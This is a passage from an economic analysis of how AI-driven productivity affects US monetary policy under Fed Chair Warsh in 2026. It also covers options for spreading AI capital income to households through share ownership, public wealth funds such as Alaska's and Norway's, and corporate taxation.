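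Musalem would keep restraining demand and inflation now, and lower rates later if the productivity gains arrive and inflation eases. He argued that if the Fed tolerates inflation in the meantime, the public may stop believing that it will return to 2%. Lenders would then demand higher long-term rates, which would discourage the investment that low rates were supposed to encourage. As a warning, he cited the 1970s, when the Fed overestimated productivity growth and blamed inflation on oil.

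The 25% figure is somewhat out of date. It came just after two weak quarters, and productivity then grew at an annualised 3.6% in the third quarter. The newer data strengthen Warsh's case but don't settle it, because growth over the full year was 2.1%.

Other Fed officials argue that even a real productivity boom might not lead to lower rates. Vice Chair Philip Jefferson said in November that lasting productivity growth could make firms want to invest more, which could raise interest rates even if inflation declined (Rugaber 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*). Fed governor Michael Barr had also pointed to a higher neutral rate earlier in the year. If they are right, AI productivity gains could make mortgages more expensive for young families.

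Philip Lane, a member of the European Central Bank's Executive Board, doubts in *AI and monetary policy* (2026) that households will behave as the models assume. He thinks people will learn gradually how AI affects their own income and adjust their spending just as gradually. Someone who doesn't know whether AI will double her pay or eliminate her job may well save more. That would make the early burst of inflation much smaller.

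The Chicago tests don't resolve this objection because, although people in the model act on the news more slowly, they still know exactly how much productivity will grow and for how long. Lane's households don't know that, so they fall somewhere between the people who are repeatedly surprised and those who are perfectly informed. The right interest rate for them could be higher or lower than today's.

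Lane notes that if the gains go mostly to owners of capital, who save more of their income, demand will grow less and inflation will be weaker. Musalem makes a similar point about displaced workers. The outcome that is worst for wages may therefore also allow the lowest interest rates.

The neutral rate may not stay high, either. If firms adopt AI over a couple of decades and then run out of new uses, productivity will end up higher but no longer grow faster than it did before AI, and Lane expects the neutral rate to fall back. It would remain higher only if AI permanently speeds up innovation.

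So far, there is much stronger evidence of firms spending ahead of the gains than of households doing so. Warsh said in August that investment in equipment and intangible assets such as software had grown about 9% in a year, and that AI probably accounted for more than half of this year's growth in capital spending. Consumer spending had grown a little over 2%, a healthy but moderate rate. Lane could be right about households and Musalem still right about demand, because data centres use workers, chips and electricity even if households don't spend ahead of the gains.

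### What the Fed did in the 1990s

The path of interest rates in the 1990s only partly supports the argument that a central bank should ease policy when it believes a new technology is raising productivity. Supporters of lower rates often cite that decade because the Fed chairman Alan Greenspan decided that computers had raised productivity growth before the official data showed it.

| Period | What the Fed did | Policy rate at the end |
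|---|---|---|
| July 1995 to January 1996 | Three small cuts, after doubling its rate in 1994–95 | 5.25% |
| March 1997 | One small rise | 5.50% |
| September to November 1998 | Three cuts, as financial crises spread from Asia and Russia | 4.75% |
| June 1999 to May 2000 | Six rises | 6.50% |

Greenspan's achievement was to avoid raising rates much while the economy grew fast and unemployment fell. He did not respond to higher productivity with low interest rates. According to Musalem, the policy rate stayed above 5% while core consumer price inflation fell from around 3% towards 2%, so the real rate was above 3%. The Fed cut rates in 1998 in response to the financial crisis and reversed the cuts within about a year.

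The Fed's policy rate is now between 3.75% and 4%, and core inflation is roughly 2.8%, so the real rate is a little over 1%. If the Fed followed its 1990s approach, rates would be considerably higher than they are today.

Greenspan also saw that profits and wages were rising while inflation fell, and he reasoned that only faster productivity growth could explain all three. Warsh lacks this evidence, because in 2026 profits are strong again but inflation has been rising. Musalem adds that cheap commodities, expanding trade and shrinking government deficits helped to lower inflation in the 1990s, and that these forces are now absent or reversed.

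Barlevy and colleagues suggest that productivity gains surprised people in the mid-1990s, which in their model calls for lower interest rates. By the late 1990s the gains were widely discussed, and the Fed eventually tightened policy. The present looks more like the late 1990s, since a survey they cite found that the typical economist, technology worker and member of the public all expect a significant boost to productivity growth over the next ten years.

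Greenspan's patience benefited workers. Unemployment fell to about 4%, and ordinary workers' pay finally grew faster than prices. Workers may be better able to claim a share of the gains when jobs are plentiful, which would help explain why the Economic Policy Institute found a weaker link between productivity and pay when it left out the late 1990s.

### From rate cuts to rate rises in 2026

In September the Fed under Warsh raised rates by a quarter of a percentage point, its first increase since 2023, according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026). War with Iran had broken out in February and pushed up oil prices. By August, PCE inflation was 3.7%, and Warsh told the Jackson Hole audience that the Fed's "predominant focus right now should be on prices".

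That October report also shows how much his account of AI had changed. He said AI was "hitting the demand side of the economy before it's hitting the supply side", which is roughly the St. Louis news shock. He still expected AI to make the country richer in the end.

The Fed then left rates unchanged on 28 October, though Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack voted for another rise. Warsh said most of his colleagues didn't think the economy was too strong, and gave productivity growth as part of the reason for not worrying (Rainey, 2026, *Fed Holds Rates Steady Despite Elevated Inflation*).

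The next inflation figures were higher than forecasters expected. Consumer prices rose 0.4% in October, and core prices, which exclude food and energy, rose 0.3%. A government shutdown a year earlier had left no official figure for comparison, but one former Fed economist estimated annual inflation at 4.0% overall and 2.8% for core prices (Rugaber 2026, *Inflation runs hotter than expected*). Unemployment was 4.1%. Rugaber considered another interest rate rise in December highly likely, and Waller said it could be half a point.

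Warsh spoke about AI again on 16 November, in San Francisco, and did not mention inflation. He described three scenarios that Fed staff were working on and stressed that they were not forecasts. In the best one, gains are "shared broadly across labor and the owners of capital", growth stays above its long-run average and almost everyone who wants a job has one (Pringle 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*). In another, growth is also strong but automation pushes unemployment above normal (Inquisitr 2026, *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses*). In the third, AI investments disappoint, share prices fall and the economy slows.

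AI is only a small part of the inflation problem. EconoTimes' *US consumer prices rise 0.4% in October from prior month* (2026) put PCE inflation at 3.6% in September, which is 1.6 points above target. Goldman estimates that the AI boom added 0.3 points to core inflation, partly through chips and electricity, which would be about a fifth of that excess. Petrol prices, by contrast, rose more than 37% in a year.

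AI can't yet do much to bring inflation down. Total factor productivity has grown about 0.4 percentage points a year faster since 2019 than in the previous twelve years. Even if AI had caused all of the extra growth and firms had passed the full gain on to customers through prices, it would have offset only a quarter of the amount by which inflation exceeded its target.

### How a mistake reaches households

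If the Fed keeps rates too low because it expects gains that don't arrive, workers see prices rise before their pay does. Pay usually adjusts about once a year, while prices can change at any time. Hourly compensation grew at an annual rate of about 2.9% in the third quarter. If it kept growing at that rate while prices rose 3.7%, a worker's hourly compensation would buy about 0.8% less after a year, even though she was producing more.

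Homeowners with fixed-rate mortgages would gain from that inflation because their payments wouldn't change, but people who haven't bought yet wouldn't benefit. If lenders came to expect higher inflation and mortgage rates rose from 6% to 7%, the monthly payment on a new 30-year, $300,000 loan would increase from about $1,800 to $2,000. And if the Fed eventually had to force inflation down, many people could lose their jobs, as happened in the severe recession that ended the inflation of the 1970s.

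Keeping interest rates too high does harm by raising unemployment. If AI has raised what the economy can produce, but the Fed doesn't believe it and keeps unemployment half a percentage point higher than necessary, roughly 850,000 more Americans are out of work. People who keep their jobs also lose, because employers can fill vacancies without offering much. The gain then shows up as lower inflation than the Fed intended, which helps people on fixed incomes but does little for people looking for work.

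Warsh said in August that people without financial assets suffer most when the Fed misjudges the economy. They own no shares that could rise with inflation and have few savings to live on between jobs.

Interest rates are also a poor tool for helping workers displaced by AI while the economy is booming. Cheaper borrowing can raise demand for builders and nurses, but it can't restore the value of a clerk's skills. If the Fed kept cutting rates until every displaced clerk found work, it would probably push up prices long before it succeeded.

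## How widely capital income can be spread by ownership or by tax

A clerk who loses her job to AI can still receive income from capital if she owns some, or if a government taxes the people who do and pays her part of the money. Both methods already exist, but neither comes close to replacing a wage. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a public fund since 1982, and most governments tax company profits.

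### Who owns American shares

The Federal Reserve estimates that in the third quarter of 2025 the richest 1% of US households held $28.3 trillion of company shares and mutual funds (*Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%*) and the next 9% held $20.9 trillion (a companion series). Together they held more than 87% of the total, Hillary Remy reported in an April 2026 article reposted as *Richest 1% Has More Than The 90% At The Bottom, In USA*. The bottom half held 1.1%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*.

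These figures imply the following averages, if there are about 134 million households.

| Households, ranked by wealth | Share of all equities and funds | Average holding | Gain if prices rise 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 50% | $21 million | $2.1 million |
| Next 9% | 37% | $1.7 million | $173,000 |
| Next 40% | 12% | $126,000 | $12,600 |
| Bottom half | 1% | $9,300 | $930 |

The richest 0.1% held $13.3 trillion in shares, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%*. That is nearly half of the top 1%'s holdings and about 21 times what the bottom half held. Shares are more concentrated than wealth overall, of which the top 1% held 31.7%, according to CBS News.

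The table leaves out workplace pensions, which are distributed much more equally. The top 1% has about 12% of the money in defined-contribution plans, such as 401(k)s, which give each worker an account that rises and falls with the market. That figure adds the Federal Reserve's *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements* for most of the top 1% to its figure for the top 0.1%. The top 1% has under 7% of defined-benefit pensions, but these promise a set income, so when share prices rise, the gain goes mainly to the employer or state that has to fund them.

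About 58% of American adults own some stock, including through retirement accounts, according to an April 2026 Gallup survey reported by KBEW 98 Country. In Germany, the shareholders' association Deutsches Aktieninstitut counted about 12 million people with shares or equity funds in 2024, roughly 17% of those aged 14 and over. The German count misses some pension holdings, which exaggerates the gap. But most Germans rely on a state pension that current workers pay for, so a rise in share prices does little for their retirement.

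### What a 10% rise is worth to a typical family

The averages in the table overstate what most households own, because a few large holdings pull them up. Beren (2026) reports in *58% of Americans Own Stocks* that the median holding for the bottom half was $12,600 in the Fed's 2022 survey. This figure appears to cover only families that own stock. The median across all families is probably lower, since 42% own none.

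A 10% rise in share prices adds $1,260 to the typical family's $12,600 holding. Spending 4% of that gain each year would give the family about $50. The average household in the 90th to 99th percentiles gains $173,000 from the same rise, which would provide about $6,900 a year at the same spending rate. Share prices have risen a lot since 2022, but even if the typical family's holding has doubled, a 10% rise would add only about $100 a year to its income.

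The figure for richer households may be somewhat too high, because the Fed counts shares in privately held corporations as corporate equities. A family that owns a chain of car dealerships, for example, won't necessarily gain when NVIDIA's shares rise.

### What ordinary share ownership misses

Until recently, most people couldn't buy shares in the leading model developers. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026. Anthropic followed on 19 November, selling 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each. It raised a further $26 billion by selling shares privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI has not yet listed. It filed confidential papers in June (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026), and in August its finance chief told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, *OpenAI will go public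 in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026).

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). That implies about 18 billion shares, of which the public offering covered only about 6%. Anthropic set aside up to a fifth of the offering for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), or a little over 1% of the company.

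Much of the increase in value also came before the public could buy shares. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May. At the offer price it was worth roughly $1.5 trillion, or about $1.4 trillion excluding the money raised in the offering, so earlier owners gained around 40% in six months. Retirement savers will get some exposure through index funds, but most of these funds weight a company by the shares available to trade, and few will be available at first.

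Foreigners also own about 40% of the shares in American companies, Rosenthal and Mucciolo (2024) estimate in *Who's Left to Tax?*. Gains on those shares raise incomes in places such as London and Oslo. Households elsewhere that own no shares in the companies selling American AI receive none of these gains, even if they use it every day.

A higher share price gives the owner no cash to spend until they sell the shares or borrow against them. Large American companies pay out a little over 1% of their market value in dividends each year, or roughly $150 on a $12,600 holding. Most of the rest of the return comes as price gains, which can disappear. Shares made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026).

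### How Alaska and Norway pay households

Alaska puts part of its oil revenue into a fund now worth more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 for each resident. Everyone who has lived there for a full calendar year, including children, can claim the same dividend. It has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000, and was $1,000 in 2025, or $4,000 for a family of four.

Alaska's dividend doesn't seem to stop people working. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had similar employment before the dividend began. The share of Alaskans with a job did not change, while the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu suggest that some people worked less, but that households spent their dividends locally, which created jobs. A national payment might do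 less to create jobs if people spent more of it on imports. The result is also weak evidence of how people would respond to a payment large enough to live on.

Berman and Reamey (2016), in *Permanent Fund Dividends and Poverty in Alaska*, estimated that the dividend lifts 15,000 to 25,000 people above the poverty line each year, or 2% to 3% of the population. They calculated this by subtracting the dividend from each family's income, which assumes that nobody would have earned more without it.

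Norway's oil fund is worth about $2 trillion, or around $350,000 per resident, but it makes no direct payments to residents. The government can spend about 3% of the fund's value in a typical year, or more than $10,000 per resident, which covers roughly a quarter of the national budget. Norwegians benefit through hospitals, schools and lower taxes. Texas and New Mexico also have public funds, which they use mainly for education, according to Fortune (2026).

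Norway's sovereign wealth fund invests only abroad and owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, including stakes in the largest American AI suppliers. Norwegians therefore share in the profits of companies that their government could hardly tax. Other countries without AI suppliers could do the same, though few have Norway's oil money to invest.

### The children's accounts created in 2025

The US tax law of July 2025 gives every American citizen born from 2025 to 2028 $1,000 in a "Trump account". The money is invested in low-fee funds that track US share prices, and the child generally can't withdraw any of it before the year they turn 18. Families, employers and others can together contribute up to $5,000 a year. Michael and Susan Dell pledged $6.25 billion to put $250 into the accounts of 25 million older children.

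As in the earlier baby-bonus example, $1,000 would grow to about $2,400 by age 18 if shares earn 5% a year after inflation. A family that also adds $5,000 every year would have about $143,000, roughly 60 times as much. The accounts could therefore widen the wealth gap between children, even though every eligible child would own something. Children born after 2028 will get no federal deposit unless Congress extends it.

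### What a fund would need to pay each adult $1,000

A fund that earns 4% a year needs $25,000 per adult to pay each of them $1,000 a year. For about 270 million American adults, that is $6.75 trillion, or about a fifth of annual GDP and about 12% of the equities and mutual funds that households own. If the 4% return is after inflation, the payment keeps up with prices.

To build the fund over 20 years at the same return, the government would have to put in about $227 billion a year, and households would receive nothing until the fund was complete. It could instead start paying households immediately by raising $270 billion a year in tax, about 60% of federal corporate income tax revenue in fiscal year 2025.

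### What limits a tax on capital

Governments tax income from capital more lightly than income from work. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated effective tax rates of 25% to 34% on labour and about 5% on equipment and software after the 2017 tax cuts. A 2025 law kept the rate on equipment low by permanently allowing firms to deduct its full cost at once. Chao (2026), in *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition*, cites this research as a reason to reform the tax code, because a firm may replace a worker with software even when the switch saves money only after tax.

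The deduction that lowers the tax rate on new equipment exempts only the normal return on an investment, so AI profits above that return are still taxed. A bigger gap in taxation arises when the profit reaches shareholders.

If someone buys $100 of shares that grow 7% a year and pay no dividends, the shares are worth $761 after 30 years. The owner owes tax on the gain only when selling. At the top federal rate on long-term gains, 23.8%, the tax is $157 and the owner keeps $604. An annual tax of about 12% on the return would leave the same amount, so deferring the tax cuts the effective rate by about half. If the owner dies without selling, the heirs owe no income tax on the gain made during the owner's lifetime. Rosenthal and Mucciolo find that only about a quarter of US corporate stock is in accounts where American households pay tax on dividends and gains. Most of the rest belongs to foreigners,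 retirement plans and charities.

#### Moving profits to low-tax countries

Multinational companies can also choose where much of their profit appears. Suppose an American AI supplier sells €100 of subscriptions through its German subsidiary, and providing them costs €50. If the €50 of profit were all taxed in Germany at about 30%, the government would receive €15. But the supplier can place the rights to its model in an Irish subsidiary, which charges the German subsidiary a licence fee. If that fee leaves only €5 of profit in Germany, the German government receives €1.50, and the other €45 is taxable in Ireland at 15% or less.

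When one company in a group pays another for the right to use an AI model, tax authorities require the fee to match what an unrelated company would pay. Nobody else sells rights to the same model, so the correct fee is hard to establish. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2023) estimated that multinationals shifted 36% of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens in 2015.

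Many countries have since adopted a 15% minimum tax on large multinationals. This reduces the gain from shifting profits, though in the German example shifting would still halve the tax on the €45. In January 2026, the countries that negotiate these rules through the OECD agreed to exempt American multinationals from the main cross-border parts of the tax. Each country can still collect 15% on profit recorded within its own borders.

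#### Countries that use AI but don't supply it

Even without profit shifting, a country that only buys AI would collect little corporate tax from the companies that sell it. Tax rules mostly allow profit to be taxed where a company has its staff, equipment and intellectual property. If clerks in such a country lose work to American software, the country loses tax on their wages, while most of the tax on profit from the software goes elsewhere.

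A government can tax sales instead. European countries already charge value-added tax on chatbot subscriptions that households buy from abroad. But businesses reclaim the VAT they pay, and consumers probably bear most of the rest. Some governments have also taxed the local revenue of large technology companies. A 3% levy on the $8 fee in the earlier supplier example would bring in 24 cents, though the supplier might raise the fee in response. Such levies also risk retaliation. Canada dropped its 3% digital services tax in June 2025, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

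### Who bears a tax on company profits

Shareholders don't bear the whole cost of a corporate tax. It can lower wages by discouraging investment, as Albrecht warns about taxes on savings, or by leaving a company less profit to share with its staff.

German municipalities set their own rates of local business tax. In *Do Higher Corporate Taxes Reduce Wages?*, Fuest, Peichl and Siegloch (2018) compared wages in municipalities that changed the rate with wages in those that did not, and found that workers bore about half of the tax burden. Young, low-skilled and female workers lost the most. In *Who Benefits from State Corporate Tax Cuts?*, Suárez Serrato and Zidar (2016) estimated that owners of American firms receive about 40% of the gain from a state corporate tax cut, workers 30% to 35%, and landowners the rest.

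The newest American evidence comes from *The Efficiency-Equity Tradeoff of the Corporate Income Tax*, by Kennedy, Dobridge and colleagues, which compared firms whose tax rate fell sharply under the 2017 law with similar firms that pay tax under different rules. Earnings rose for executives and for the best-paid tenth of each firm's staff, but did not detectably change for everyone else.

If a corporate tax funded a payment of $1,000 per adult and workers bore half of the tax, adults would lose an average of $500 in wages. If workers bore 25%, as the Congressional Budget Office assumes, the average loss would be $250. In either case, low earners would still gain more than they lost, unless they bore an unusually large part of the wage loss, as in Germany.

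A tax on AI suppliers would probably fall more heavily on owners than these studies suggest. A firm can easily avoid a local tax by expanding in the next town, and the German effects were largest among firms that operated in only one place. NVIDIA earns far more than it needs to justify making another chip, so a tax on that extra profit gives it less reason to cut investment. But its highly paid engineers, many of whom are partly paid in shares, would bear some of the cost.

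### From children's accounts to public stakes

Governments and companies have proposed much larger schemes since 2025, but little of what is already law pays households anything.

| Measure | Status | Direct payment to households |
|---|---|---|
| Children's accounts | US law since July 2025 | $1,000 once, for children born 2025–28 |
| US government stakes in Intel and IBM | Already agreed | None |
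| Britain's £500 million AI venture fund | Launched in 2026 | None |
| Sanders's AI wealth fund | Bill introduced in June 2026 | About $1,000 a person each year |
| Trump's public stakes in AI companies | Under discussion | Not specified |
| Giving the government 5% of OpenAI | Reported talks | About $6 an adult each year, at a 4% return |

#### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on AI companies, paid in shares to a sovereign wealth fund. It covers any company with annual AI revenue of at least $200 million, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). Companies with other businesses would have to split off the AI part. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund and vote its shares. His Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign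 Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual dividend could pay everyone just over $1,000.

The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of 343 million people. But most AI companies pay small dividends or none, so the fund would have to sell shares or use its votes to demand larger dividends. If the shares earned only 4% a year, paying out 5% would slowly shrink the fund. The senator's office says the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if the companies lost value. The public would bear some too, because a 30% fall in share prices would cut the payment to about $710 per person.

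The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would also take half of any new shares that a company issues, including shares for employees. The tax would apply to stock options and awards when staff receive the shares, even if the company granted the options or awards earlier. This would make it expensive to raise money from new investors or pay staff in shares, at a time when AI companies are trying to fund data centres.

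American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* objects that the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would reach well beyond the leading firms and give the government bad incentives as a shareholder. The second objection is serious for households because a government that depends on the dividend has less reason to encourage the competition that would lower prices. If a public fund owned half of an AI supplier and the supplier raised its fee by $1, the fund would gain up to 50 cents while customers lost the full dollar. According to a summary of the bill, it tells the commissioners to promote fair competition, but they would also have to keep the fund solvent.

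The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes that companies or their shareholders might also challenge the bill's constitutionality.

#### Offers from the White House and AI companies

President Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. According to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026), one proposal was for OpenAI to donate shares to a Public Wealth Fund, while Anthropic stayed out. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism existed for giving the public such shares. The Congressional Research Service reported that the White House had published no details by July.

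OpenAI then reportedly discussed giving the US government 5% of the company (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). At the $850 billion valuation that Stan gives, the stake would be worth $42.5 billion. A 4% return would be $1.7 billion a year, or about $6 per adult. To pay each adult $1,000 a year at that return, the fund would need about 160 stakes of the same value.

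OpenAI and Anthropic have both supported the general idea of public wealth funds, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that taxes on AI companies could pay for a basic income, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *Public Ownership of Big AI?*. Sanders told NPR that OpenAI's Sam Altman "was not enthusiastic" about Sanders's version of a fund. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman suggests that the companies may want protection against regulation and Chinese competition. A 5% government stake would be a good deal for the companies if it made the government reluctant to regulate them.

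### Speed, risk and political durability

A tax can start paying people much sooner than a fund built from annual savings. Congress could raise the corporate rate and send out payments the following year, while a fund that took 20 years to build would come too late for a 57-year-old clerk. Supporters of public ownership can reply that a tax on profits raises nothing from a company that makes losses. OpenAI's losses were widening in August, yet investors already valued it at hundreds of billions of dollars. A government that took shares now would have a claim on later profits before the company's other owners became richer and harder to tax. But lawsuits could also delay the transfer of shares, and the fund would have to sell some of them to pay anyone soon.

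Owning shares exposes a household to falls in the stock market. According to the Congressional Research Service, eight technology companies with large AI businesses make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500 index of large US companies. If they lost half their value, the index would fall by at least 20%. A fund that held only AI companies would fall much further. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns shares in thousands of companies and still lost 14% in 2022.

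Shares protect people against the risk that AI moves income from wages to profits, because they should rise in value when that happens. They don't protect people if the AI boom collapses and jobs are lost as a result. Tax revenue is also unsteady. Federal corporate tax receipts fell by more than 60% between 2007 and 2009. The government could borrow to keep payments going, as it did then, but a fund that can't borrow has to cut its dividend or sell shares while prices are low. The fund can soften the cut by basing each payment on its average value over several years.

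Supporters of funds often argue that people will defend a dividend from property they own more strongly than a benefit paid from taxes. Payments from general taxation can be fragile. In 2021 Congress temporarily expanded the child tax credit, and the US child poverty rate fell to 5.2%. The expansion lapsed after one year, pandemic relief payments also ended, and the rate rose to 12.4%. But Social Security has paid pensions from a tax on wages since 1940, and it has lasted partly because workers feel they have earned their pensions.

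Individual accounts are probably the hardest to take back. Britain gave every child born from September 2002 a small investment account. It stopped opening new ones in 2011 to save money, but children who already had accounts kept them. A dividend from a shared fund is easier to cut. Alaska's governor halved the state's dividend in 2016 when oil revenue fell, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that legislators could decide its size. The traditional formula would have paid each resident about $3,800 in 2025, nearly four times what they received.
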